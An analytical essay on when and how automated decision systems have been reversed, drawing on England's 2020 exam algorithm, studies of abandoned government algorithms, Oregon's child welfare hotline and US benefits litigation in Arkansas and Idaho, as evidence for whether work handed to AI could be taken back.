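# What made it possible to reverse automation, and whether the same conditions would hold for widespread AI

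## What counts as reversing automation, and what a reversal requires

Automation reversal means stopping an automated system and returning its work or decisions to people. Governments and companies more often automate than reverse automation, but some have reversed it. Oregon's Department of Human Services stopped using an algorithm that helped screen child welfare calls, and a Dutch court ordered the national government to stop using one that looked for benefits fraud among low-income residents. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes both cases, along with campaigns that failed to get a system shut down.

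If offices, hospitals and firms hand work to artificial intelligence (AI) and later regret it, they will need a way to take it back, and they might not have one. Under the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, many small handovers could add up to a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Past reversals of automation are about the closest thing to evidence on whether work could be taken back from AI, though the systems involved were often much simpler than current AI.

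The closest idea in the research literature is algorithm abandonment, which Johnson and colleagues define as a decision to stop developing, deploying or using an algorithm because of its actual or potential harms. This is broader than automation reversal because it includes systems that were never put into use, and narrower because it excludes working systems dropped to save money. It also does not specify who does the work afterwards. For example, the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew a chatbot called Tessa after users reported that it gave harmful advice. The association had fired its hotline staff shortly before. Withdrawing the chatbot was abandonment, but it would have been a reversal only if people had gone back to answering the calls.

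Four other responses look similar from outside.

- **Repair** keeps the system and changes it. When outside researchers found flaws in a model that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, Epic rebuilt it with different inputs and a different target, and hospitals went on using a model.
- **Replacement** puts another automated system in the old one's place, so people get no work back.
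- **A pause** stops the system but leaves a restart open. The US Federal Trade Commission's five-year ban on facial recognition at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid sits on the border, because it has an end date.
- **Cancellation before launch** ends a project while people are still doing the work, as happened with a planned algorithm for allocating home care in Missouri.

Counting repairs or cancellations as reversals would make reversing automation look easier than it is. Neither requires people to take over a task that a machine has been doing, which may well be the hardest part of a reversal.

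### The steps and the conditions

A reversal has four parts: someone notices harm or failure, someone with authority decides to stop, people and procedures take over the work, and the organisation or somebody else bears the cost. Johnson and colleagues divide the process into six phases (discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and "death") and stress that real cases loop back and skip phases. Four of the six come before the decision, but for automation reversal, what happens after it deserves at least as much attention.

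Five conditions may explain why some reversals succeed. Public exposure applies to the first step and also puts pressure on whoever takes the second, the decision to stop. Legal force, meaning a court order, a regulator's ban or a credible threat of either, also affects that decision. The third step depends on retained expertise, meaning people inside the organisation or within its reach who can still do the work by hand, and on a manual fallback, a documented way of working without the system. Modest exit costs matter at the last step. An exit cost is what it takes from now on to stop the system, restore the human process and adjust everything that depends on the system. It excludes money already spent, which no later decision can recover. Managers anticipate exit costs, so a high one can prevent a reversal at the second step.

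Exposure and legal force are often triggers that make an organisation consider reversal. The other three are enabling conditions, which must be in place for the organisation to go through with it.

A condition for reversal can be necessary, sufficient or accelerating. A necessary condition is one without which no reversal happens, a sufficient condition is one that always leads to a reversal, and an accelerating condition only brings forward a reversal that would have happened anyway. A single case can disprove a claim that a condition is necessary or sufficient. One reversal without a court ruling shows that rulings are not necessary. One system that survives heavy criticism shows that exposure is not sufficient. Takaful, an algorithm that allocates cash aid in Jordan, was still in use when Johnson and colleagues wrote, despite a public campaign against it. Showing that a condition only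 sped up a reversal is harder, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Known cases also skew towards those that reached the press (a selection effect), so exposure will appear in nearly all of them whether or not it helped cause the reversal.

None of the five looks sufficient alone, because strength in one does not make up for a gap in another. A judge can order an agency to stop using an algorithm within days, but training people to replace it takes longer. Johnson and colleagues report that after courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for benefits, officials "scrambled" to build a new process and train people to run it. Retained expertise comes closest to being necessary, since work cannot return to people who are unable to do it. But an organisation that has lost that expertise can still retrain or rehire, which adds to its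 exit costs.

### England's exam grades in August 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. The exams included A levels, usually taken at 18, which largely decide university places, and GCSEs, taken at 16. The Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to oversee calculated grades instead, with a national spread of grades similar to that of earlier years.

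Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. For each subject, schools submitted the grade that teachers thought each student would most likely have achieved, along with a rank order of the students. A statistical model then predicted the spread of grades for each school in each subject from the school's past results, adjusting for whether that year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. The rank order determined who got which grade. Suppose the model predicted two A grades in a chemistry class of thirty, and the teachers had submitted five. The top two students kept their As, while the third, fourth and fifth dropped to a B, however good their own work had been.

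Past results are a poor guide to a class of four, so Ofqual treated small entries differently. Let *f* be the share of students at a given grade in the teachers' assessments and *P* the share that the model predicted. Let *H* be the harmonic mean of the number of students this year and the number in the historical data, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller figure. Below a lower threshold for *H*, the school got *f*, the teachers' own distribution. Above an upper threshold it got *P*. In between it got a blend:

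*w* × *f* + (1 − *w*) × *P*, where *w* = (upper threshold − *H*) / (upper threshold − lower threshold)

With thresholds of 5 and 15, one of the pairs Ofqual simulated, an *H* of 10 gives the two sources equal weight. Above the upper threshold, the teachers' ranking of students still counted, but their grades did not.

Ofqual distrusted the teachers' grades because teachers had mostly predicted how students would do on a good day. Their assessments would have lifted the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. The model removed most of that increase. It lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Most of the cuts were by one grade, and 3.5% of all entries fell by two or more. The share of students affected was larger, because most take several subjects. Nearly two-thirds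 (177,196 of 274,566) had at least one grade lowered and none raised.

Ofqual's officials told ministers on 16 March that moderating teachers' estimates fairly would be "challenging, if not impossible", according to their evidence to the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020). A government paper of 1 May warned of widespread dissatisfaction, and on 7 August officials briefed the Prime Minister's office on the risk to students who stood out from their school's record. The launch went ahead anyway. Things changed on results day, 13 August, when students across England saw their grades on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected.

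Students protested in the streets, and a petition drew about 250,000 signatures, as ITPro's *UK gov's "unfair" A-Level algorithm faces several legal challenges* reported. On 14 August, lawyers for Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old student in London, sent the formal letter that precedes a court claim, according to Leigh Day's *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading* (2020). A second proposed claim, described in Monckton Chambers' *New term and summer round-up*, challenged the lack of proper appeal routes. The government gave way before a court had ruled on either claim, so this reversal did not require a ruling. It is unclear whether the threat of one made ministers act sooner.

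Just after Scotland dropped its own calculated grades, Williamson tried to repair England's system by promising students a new appeal based on their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for the appeal at about 3 p.m. on Saturday 15 August. Williamson telephoned that evening to object to them, and Ofqual's board met at around 10 p.m. Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, told the House of Commons Education Committee that the mock-exam route looked likely, in effect, to give 85% or 90% of candidates their teachers' grade, while shutting out a few who had no access to it. It would also take time, and university places were at stake. By Sunday evening Ofqual had decided to drop the algorithm. Williamson later told Parliament that he had accepted the board's view (Hansard, *Awarding of Qualifications*, 2020). The announcement came on Monday 17 August, four days after results day. Each student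 would get the teachers' grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher (Taylor, *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, 2020).

That rule made the decision easier than most reversals would be, because no student's grade went down. It also left some of the algorithm's grades in place, since the calculated grade was the higher one for 2.2% of A-level entries.

The work then passed back to people almost instantly, because people had already done it. Schools had submitted more than 5 million grades and rank positions in June. Nobody had to recruit or train assessors, and 97.8% of final A-level grades matched the ones teachers had submitted. This was partly luck, because Ofqual had never meant the teachers' grades to stand alone. It wanted them for small classes and, Taylor told the committee, for testing different versions of the algorithm. If it had collected only the rank orders,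 which the algorithm relied on most in larger classes, it would have had to ask schools for grades in mid-August. The stored grades were arguably necessary for a reversal in four days. Without them, a reversal might still have come, but probably not within the week, and universities would have been filling their places in the meantime.

They were also a substitute for examiners' marks, which nobody could restore in August because the pandemic had stopped students from sitting the papers. England restored human judgement, but of a different and more generous kind, and the share of A-level entries at grade A or above ended up 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019. A successful reversal can also leave results less even than the algorithm did. Many critics were angry about the gap between private schools and others, and pointed out that small classes, common in private schools, were exempt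 from the algorithm. In 2019 private schools led sixth-form colleges by about 21 points at grade A and above. Ofqual's figures put the lead at about 27 points under the algorithm and 29 after its withdrawal.

The reversal did real harm, but mostly to people other than the decision-makers, for whom carrying on had become the worse option. In his *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Taylor listed disrupted university admissions, problems for teachers and harm to the following year's candidates, who would compete against inflated grades. The government lifted its temporary cap on student numbers so that universities could admit more people, according to Research Professional News' *Education secretary under pressure over university admissions following exams fiasco*. One MP on the committee said that his inbox now held more complaints about the U-turn than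 about the original results.

The policy changed before GCSE calculated grades were due out later that same week, so for 16-year-olds this was a cancellation before launch rather than a reversal.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used similar models, and according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), all four countries reissued grades based on what schools had originally submitted. These were not four independent successes, because the systems shared a design, all had teachers' grades available, and failed in the same month. English ministers were also already reacting to events in Scotland before England's results came out.

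These circumstances were unusually favourable to a reversal. The algorithm had run only once, its effects reached everyone on the same morning, and the teachers whose judgement replaced it were still in their jobs, with their answers on file. Few automated systems are like that. Many affect people for years without their knowledge, while the staff who once did the work retire or forget how to do it, and other systems come to depend on the output. Which of the five conditions still hold in those cases, and can a reversal succeed when some are missing?

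## Collections of abandoned systems: what set reversals in motion

England dropped its exam algorithm four days after students saw their grades. Three research teams have collected other cases of abandoned systems, many of which ran for months or years before being dropped. These collections are good evidence of what triggers a reversal but much weaker evidence of what makes one possible, because the researchers recorded why organisations stopped using the systems and only occasionally who did the work afterwards.

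### Sixty-one cancelled government systems

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked for automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Between February and September 2020, they asked researchers and civil society groups for examples and searched news reports, official documents and websites by keyword. They found 61 systems, 33 of them in North America, and studied 12 in depth, with 23 interviews. They warn that the list may be incomplete, and it almost certainly is, because few governments publish a register of the automated systems they use, and even fewer list those they have dropped.

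Only about half of the 61 cases could be automation reversals. Governments stopped 31 systems after putting them into use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, many of them on facial recognition. A few of those bans may still have ended some use, because some police forces could already have been trying out the technology through outside companies.

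For all 61, Redden and colleagues counted the factors that influenced the decision.

| Factor | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
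| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The counts add up to 147, about 2.4 per system, because a cancellation could have several causes. Doubts about effectiveness were the most common cause, and they can arise without a scandal. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, invited outside reviewers to evaluate PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was trying out, and decided against it partly because of their findings. Nine of the 19 cases counted as "legal action" were city councils voting for bans after years of campaigning, so lawsuits and formal complaints account for at most ten.

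Among the 31 systems already in use, critical media coverage was a factor in 17 cases, and government review or legal challenge in 18. These add up to 35, so at least four systems had both. The overlap is probably larger, since Redden and colleagues found critical coverage in almost every case that had a critical government review. Sometimes one led to the other. Canadian privacy commissioners began investigating Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police, after press reports about it, and the company then stopped offering the service in Canada. Counting factors can't show how much the press reports and the investigation each contributed to that outcome.

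The remaining 14 of the 31 had no critical coverage on record. That is a lot for a collection built partly from news searches, and it suggests that a reversal doesn't require press exposure. Exposure seems to matter more once a system is running. If the 17 cases with critical coverage are among the 24 in the full count, coverage was a factor in 17 of the 31 systems in use (55%) but only 7 of the other 30. One likely reason is that journalists were often the first to reveal that a running system existed, whereas a council can ban facial recognition without knowing of any local use.

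A bigger weakness is that all 61 systems were cancelled. Without data on criticised systems that stayed in use, we can't tell how often bad press leads to cancellation, only how often cancelled systems had bad press. Even some systems that did end took a long time to do so. Australia's Robodebt, which automated the recovery of supposed welfare overpayments, lasted nearly four years despite critical reviews and coverage.

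### Forty campaigns, some of which failed

Johnson and colleagues did include systems that survived. Of the 40 campaigns they studied, 24 had ended in abandonment and 16 had not. They found cases through three incident databases, earlier research, advice from academics and an advocacy group, and extra searches outside the US and Europe. They then chose cases that covered different fields and had enough public documentation for a timeline. The 24 out of 40 is therefore not a success rate, since campaigns that faded without enough documentation were left out. The team also counted a product as abandoned if even one place had stopped using it.

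Pittsburgh's experiment with predictive policing went through all six phases the paper describes: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The city began the pilot with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in February 2017 without telling residents. Discovery came in October 2018, when the researchers published an evaluation. In the diagnosis phase, students at the university filed a records request and learned that the city had introduced the system without meaningfully consulting the communities it was policing. Dissemination followed in June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, with online teach-ins and a petition that drew 3,600 signatures. In the dialogue phase, the city replied that the pilot had ended. The decision came that September, when the council permanently banned predictive policing. The death phase covers whatever happens after such a decision,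 including any attempt to repair past harm.

The process took about three and a half years. Residents did not know about the system for the first 20 months, and another 20 passed before the campaign took off. It is unclear whether the campaign ended the pilot or only got the city to announce that it was over.

Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot, was abandoned much faster. A user posted screenshots of its advice, an executive at the association accused her of lying and then retracted the accusation, and two days after the post the association announced that it would shut the chatbot down. Johnson and colleagues found that complaints settled in private were less likely to end in abandonment. When Zoom users complained that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin, the company invited one of them to a call, and the public never learned what it had promised.

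Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice. Courts or regulators forced others to, but that took much longer.

The study lists seven factors to explain why some campaigns won quickly while others dragged on or failed. Probably the most important is whether a system affects its own users or people who do not know it is there. Someone talking to a chatbot can see a bad answer, save it and leave, but someone whose face the police have run through a database may never find out. Public notice matters for the same reason. Missouri published its plans for a home care algorithm in advance, which gave legal aid groups time to have nurses fill out assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate how the algorithm would affect them.

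That kind of test depends on another factor, access, which is whether independent people can get the system or realistic data to run through it. Once they find a problem, the visibility of their criticism also matters, because many owners responded only after a post went viral or the press covered the story.

Three other factors have less to do with what outsiders can see. The first is the owner's reason for automating. Some owners valued an algorithm because leasing agents or nurse assessors had "too much empathy" to raise rents or cut care hours, and these owners have little reason to want people back in the job. The other two are how receptive regulators and legislators are and how many other processes depend on the system.

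Jordan's cash aid algorithm, Takaful, is a good example of a system that is hard for the people it assesses to challenge. The government launched it in May 2019 and refuses to release the poverty indicators it uses. Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents in October 2021 and published its findings in June 2023, four years after the launch. By then officials had repaired the system once after complaints, so that it judged who was eligible but no longer how much they should get.

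Tessa and Takaful differ not only in visibility but also in how easy they are to shut down. Tessa is a standalone chatbot that its owner can switch off in an afternoon, while Takaful is a benefits algorithm inside a bureaucracy that needs its output. Consumer products might be abandoned faster because people can see what they do, or because they are easier to shut down, and 40 hand-picked cases cannot separate those explanations. The study also misses systems whose subjects never found out about them, because those systems never provoked a campaign. The disadvantage of being an unaware subject is therefore probably larger than these 40 cases suggest.

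### What an incident database leaves out

The newest of the three studies, *To Build or Not to Build* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), gathered cases in two ways, which makes it possible to examine this selection effect directly. Chappidi and Singh started with the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced database of incidents and controversies involving algorithms, which held 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field that describes the owner's response for words such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", which gave 143 entries. They then removed 52 that did not involve an AI system or in which the owner had not really abandoned the system. That left 91 abandonments between 2016 and 2025, 77 of them after deployment.

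The researchers also surveyed 28 practitioners, including people who build, manage or monitor AI systems, about projects that their organisations had abandoned or, in the respondent's view, should have. The survey produced 17 cases. For both sets of cases, they recorded which of six kinds of factor had played a part.

| Factor | Incident cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
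| Stakeholder feedback | 45 (49%) | 8 (47%) |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 (41%) | 1 (6%) |
| Development problems | 23 (25%) | 14 (82%) |
| Organisational dynamics | 10 (11%) | 9 (53%) |
| Resource limits | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

These counts come from the paper's table. Its text gives slightly different counts for the incident cases: 48 for stakeholder feedback, 38 for legal concerns, 26 for development problems and 3 for organisational dynamics.

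In the database, organisations abandon AI systems over ethics and law, and hardly ever over money. The practitioners described nearly the opposite. Much of the difference arises because the database collects controversies, so it leaves out projects that quietly ran out of budget.

A rough calculation shows how strong that filter would need to be. Among the incident cases, 81 abandonments involved an ethical concern and 10 did not. Five of the 17 survey cases were systems that respondents thought should have been abandoned but were not. Of the 12 that were abandoned, 3 involved an ethical concern and 9 did not. If those 12 reflected the true mix, an abandonment with an ethical concern would have to be about 24 times as likely to enter the database as one without, which is not absurd for a database of this kind.

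But the 12 cases probably do not reflect the true mix of reversals. Most ended before deployment, at stages such as collecting data or defining the problem. An unused system has had little chance to discriminate or provoke a lawsuit, so ethical and legal concerns would be rarer among such projects even if the news covered every abandonment. Only one, a chatbot for public assistance applications, ended at the deployment stage. Its respondent ticked ethical concerns, development problems, organisational dynamics and resource limits, but not legal concerns or stakeholder feedback.

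The two sets are therefore not strictly comparable, and with so few survey cases the percentages are unreliable. Excluding the five projects that went ahead doesn't remove the contrast, since resource limits still figure in 6 of the remaining 12 cases and legal concerns in 1. Neither set covers the most important group for automation reversal well. These are systems in regular use that an organisation dropped without publicity, and nobody seems to have counted them.

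Stakeholder feedback is the only factor with nearly the same share in both sets, but it may not mean the same thing in each. In the incident cases it was often social media backlash, investigative reporting or criticism from advocacy groups. The survey category also covers objections from clients, colleagues and intended users, who can end a project without anyone outside hearing about it.

The repository can also be used to estimate how often a controversy ends in abandonment, which Redden and colleagues' collection could not. The 91 cases make up 4.3% of its entries. The true share must be somewhat higher, because some entries concern scams or datasets with no system to switch off, and volunteers may not have recorded what happened later. But a great deal of information would have to be missing for abandonment to be the normal outcome. Most owners of criticised systems appear to keep them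 in use, with or without repairs.

### Oregon's child abuse hotline

In 2018 Oregon's Department of Human Services began giving screeners on its child abuse hotline a computed risk score for the reports they received. The score estimated how likely a child was to end up in foster care or the family was to face investigation in future. Screeners considered it when deciding whether to send a social worker, but the decision was theirs.

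In April 2022 the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation of the tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on which Oregon had modelled its own. The story, which WHYY carried as *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, questioned whether the tool was reliable and whether it might harden racial disparities. The AP reviewed research that found the Allegheny algorithm would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children, compared with about half of all other children. On 19 May Oregon's agency emailed its staff that they would stop using the state's algorithm at the end of June.

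Johnson and colleagues use Oregon as an example of media coverage playing a critical role, and the timing seems to fit, since by their count the state decided to drop its tool just two weeks after the AP story. But *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke 2022) reported that US Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon had also contacted the agency after the story to ask about racial bias, and that he welcomed the decision as a sign that it was taking those concerns seriously.

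The agency's spokesman, Jake Sunderland, denied any connection with the coverage, according to Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse* (2022). He said the agency had chosen in 2021 to replace its whole screening process with a method called Structured Decision Making. The new method relies on information about the particular family, so it could not include the risk score, which came from aggregate data.

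Documents support a good part of the agency's denial that the AP investigation prompted the change, though public agencies have an obvious motive to deny such influence. The Oregon Department of Human Services' *Oregon Child Abuse Hotline Annual Report 2024* dates the work on the new method to 2020, when the state began a partnership with Evident Change. Evident Change's manual for the Oregon version, *SDM Screening and Response Priority Assessment Policy and Procedures* (2021), is dated November 2021, five months before the AP investigation.

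These documents show that a new screening process was coming, but not when the agency decided to drop the risk score entirely. Sunderland told Ho and Burke that this decision was recent. The AP story may have hastened it, or discouraged anyone who wanted to keep the score in some form. On this evidence, exposure at most sped up the reversal in Oregon, and it may have had no effect.

Allegheny County kept its screening tool, even though it was the one the AP had investigated. Officials there called the research "hypothetical" and pointed out that social workers could always override the score. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page still describes the tool as one that staff use, more than ten years after its introduction in August 2016. Oregon, which had borrowed the idea, stopped using its own tool. Among the many differences between the two, one that stands out is that Oregon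 already had another method of screening calls on the way.

Oregon's reversal was also relatively easy because its screeners had never stopped making the decisions, so they had no lost skill to rebuild. The replacement tool, Structured Decision Making, still guides their judgement with definitions, examples and criteria, and they received coaching in it throughout 2023, according to the Oregon Department of Human Services' *Oregon Child Abuse Hotline Annual Report 2023*. Willamette Week gave 30 June 2022 as the date of the switch, but the annual reports say the new tool arrived in August, so either the old score lasted longer than announced or screeners worked for some weeks with neither.

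Ho and Burke's article mentions a second Oregon algorithm, meant to help decide when foster children could return to their families. The agency had paused that pilot months earlier because the data were inadequate, and did not expect to restart it soon. It had also considered three other algorithms but built none. The article does not link these decisions to a scandal, and the public learned of them as background to a story about the hotline.

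### Does scandal cause reversals?

Publicity and reversal can occur together for several reasons. Bad press can force an owner to abandon a system. A serious defect can cause bad press and, separately, lead the owner to abandon the system. The decision to abandon it can also be newsworthy, so that coverage follows the reversal.

Publicity seems to have caused some reversals. The association behind Tessa publicly defended its chatbot until the screenshots spread, and there is no sign that it had already planned to close it that week. England's ministers had known about the exam algorithm's weaknesses for months but changed course only when students protested. In both cases the owner was committed to the system until the scandal, then dropped it within days. Oregon's case is different because work on a replacement was under way before the publicity.

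Scandal probably causes some reversals, particularly sudden ones, but for many others it mainly explains why people outside the organisation know about them. The published collections therefore almost certainly overstate how often scandal causes reversal. If many managers have quietly switched off systems that did not work or cost too much, the collections could also make reversal look more dependent on outside pressure than it is.

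Some systems affect people without their knowledge, and nobody can complain about, audit or sue over an algorithm they have never heard of. The owner can still find a fault and act on it, but if the owner is satisfied, disclosure by a journalist, a researcher or the government itself may be the only way to start a reversal.

### After the shutdown

Stopping a system returns future decisions to people but does not undo past ones. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an owner abandoned an algorithm after deployment, the owner did not reconsider the harmful decisions already made with it. As far as they could tell, nobody went back to the résumés that an abandoned hiring algorithm had rejected, and child welfare officials did not reopen investigations they had closed. Most owners paid no compensation either. Exceptions included England's reissued grades and a settlement in Idaho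 that protected the home care budgets of people whose benefits an algorithm had cut.

The longer a system has run, the less a reversal can undo. England could correct the grades its algorithm gave because they covered only one summer and there was a teacher's grade on file for each. An employer that has screened applicants by algorithm for four years has no human assessment on file for each applicant. To correct its past decisions, it would need people to read four years of applications on top of the new ones, and most of the jobs would be gone.

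Some abandoned products also reappeared elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues count PredPol, a company that sold predictions of where crime would occur, among their 24 abandoned systems. It lost customers including the Los Angeles police and the city of Palo Alto, but public records requests revealed that it still had contracts with dozens of US cities, many of them previously undisclosed. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its product, the company renamed itself Geolitica and dropped the word "predictive" from its slogan. SoundThinking, another police technology company, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and was still maintaining versions of the algorithms when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

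Chappidi and Singh had to exclude many apparent abandonments from their incident set for similar reasons. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later continued in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed the facial analysis and kept the rest. Many of the practitioners they surveyed expected their organisations to return to an abandoned project, for instance once staff had more time. Three said outsourcing had turned out to be cheaper or easier than building the system themselves, so the automation may have gone ahead with a different supplier.

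## Court cases and official inquiries: what legal force achieved

Court files and inquiry reports often cover the period after a system stopped, so they can show who did the work afterwards. Five cases about public benefits have especially full records. Legal action helped change what an agency did in all five, but Michigan's is the only one in which people clearly took back decisions that a machine had been making.

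| Case | In use from | Automated decisions stopped | Main legal ground | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care | January 2016 | May 2018; allowed again October 2018; replaced January 2019 | Poor public notice of a new rule | A different assessment method |
| Idaho disability budgets | 2011 | Still in use in March 2025 | Unfair procedure | Earlier budgets as a safeguard, no new tool |
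| Michigan unemployment fraud (MiDAS) | October 2013 | August 2015 | Unfair procedure | Decisions by agency staff |
| Dutch risk scoring (SyRI) | 2014 | February 2020 | Right to private life | Investigations without the risk reports |
| Australian welfare debts (Robodebt) | July 2016 | November 2019 | No legal basis for the debts | Refunds |

### Arkansas: a ban the agency could cure

In Arkansas, Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people wash and dress at home. Until 2016, nurses used their judgement to set each person's hours. The state's Department of Human Services then began setting hours with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorted people by diagnosis and by their answers to questions about their needs. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in June 2018 that the algorithm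 limited most people to fewer than 40 hours a week, compared with maximums of 48 or 56 under the older programmes.

Seven people sued the Arkansas Department of Human Services in January 2017. They said the switch to an algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), a summary of the state Supreme Court's decision. Twelve days after they filed, a county judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the algorithm to cut their hours, and the Supreme Court upheld that order in November. The order covered only the seven claimants, in a programme with about 8,800 members. Griffen did not ban the algorithm for everyone until May 2018, 28 months after its launch.

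The lawsuit also exposed errors. Senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the Arkansas Department of Human Services who could explain it, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a briefing by the claimants' lawyers. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), a summary of a workshop of lawyers and technical experts, adds that the system failed to account properly for cerebral palsy and diabetes, and that the software contained coding mistakes. Griffen ruled that the department had not told the public clearly enough what it was changing, according to the department's website. He did not base his decision on the officials' testimony or the algorithm's errors, and he banned the algorithm only until the department adopted the rule properly.

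Legal Aid argued that Arkansas should go back to letting nurses set the hours, as they had done less than three years earlier. But the federal government paid about 70% of the programme's costs and had approved it on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. When the state asked, a federal Medicaid official replied that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours". Kevin De Liban, the claimants' lawyer, said that the state had asked a short, slanted question and that federal rules did not require an algorithm.

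The five conditions listed earlier do not quite cover this. A manual fallback has to be lawful as well as workable, and an outside funder can rule it out. Arkansas seems to have had people who could do the work but no approved procedure for doing it.

By mid-June 2018 the department had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 overdue annual assessments. By October it had almost 2,400 unprocessed applications and more than 2,800 overdue assessments, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in April 2019. People already in the programme were arguably better off without a reassessment that might cut their hours, but new applicants had to wait for care.

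Within days, the department tried to end the ban by passing an emergency rule. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt, but the state Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. The department then complied with the original ruling by inviting comments, holding five public hearings and adopting a permanent rule. Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October 2018, less than five months after imposing it.

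The department nevertheless replaced the algorithm with a different method in January 2019. No court order required the change, though the lawsuit may well have encouraged it. The case is closer to a replacement than to an automation reversal, because the new method also relied on a formal assessment tool, although Johnson and colleagues count it as an abandonment. The new method also led to disputes. Legal Aid soon heard from about 30 people who had lost their place in the programme, and in 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a later suit over cuts and terminations, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

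### Idaho: a tool that outlasted its defeat in court

Idaho's Medicaid programme sets a yearly spending limit for each adult with a developmental disability who lives outside an institution. An assessor visits, fills in a form about the person's needs and enters the answers into a spreadsheet, which calculates the limit. For one claimant, the spreadsheet started from a fixed sum of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted the total for her other needs.

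In 2011 the state revised its formulas, and some budgets fell by more than 30%. Ritchie Eppink, a legal aid lawyer, told a US Senate committee that when he wrote to ask how the state had calculated them, it replied that the method was a trade secret (Eppink (2023), in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*). He helped 13 people sue in January 2012. Within weeks, the state disclosed the formulas under a court order, and a further order restored the claimants' budgets to their level before July 2011. The judge later extended that protection to all of the roughly 3,600 people in the programme, and a federal appeals court upheld the extension in 2015, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

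Judge Lynn Winmill then examined the tool itself. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), he found that the department had started with 3,512 records and built the formulas on 733 of them, about a fifth. It had discarded the rest because of errors, mismatched identity numbers or missing data. One record showed a budget of $24 million. The department's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of people too little money, but nobody had checked how many budgets were too low. Before the state abolished a form of human review called reconsideration, reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they looked at. People who thought their budgets were wrong were presumably the most likely to ask for a review, so 62% is not an error rate for the whole programme, but the judge still had good reason to doubt the tool.

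His legal ground was due process, the constitutional rule that the state must follow a fair procedure before taking away someone's property, which here included their benefits. US courts weigh the person's interest, the risk that the procedure leads to a wrongful loss (and how much extra safeguards would reduce it), and the government's interest, including cost. The second factor let the judge consider how accurate the tool was. He held that it was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily.

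The judge let the state keep using the tool, but told the department to work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan to improve it and test it regularly. The department also had to write down the standard for raising a budget and make sure that everyone who appealed had a suitable representative. At the time, only two programme managers handled the first stage of every appeal, and they had no written definition of the "health and safety" need that would justify more money.

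The case settled, and the judge approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised a new budget tool and aimed to finish it in 24 months. Until then, it would keep benefits at their earlier, higher level, according to a 2021 order in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al* from the US District Court for the District of Idaho. The department kept using the old tool, but people could fall back on the budget they had before it if that budget was higher.

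The department missed its goal and then a court deadline of June 2022. It had chosen a new assessment, but the publisher refused to let people in the programme see the manual, which it sold on its website for $130. The claimants challenged this secrecy in court, and the publisher pulled out of Idaho before Winmill had decided the matter. He then ruled for the claimants, and the department had to look for another tool. The department had also chosen to delay the launch after federal officials said it would have to run both assessments side by side while Idaho was receiving extra pandemic money. The judge held the department in contempt in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), though he called it "a close call" whether the department had substantially complied.

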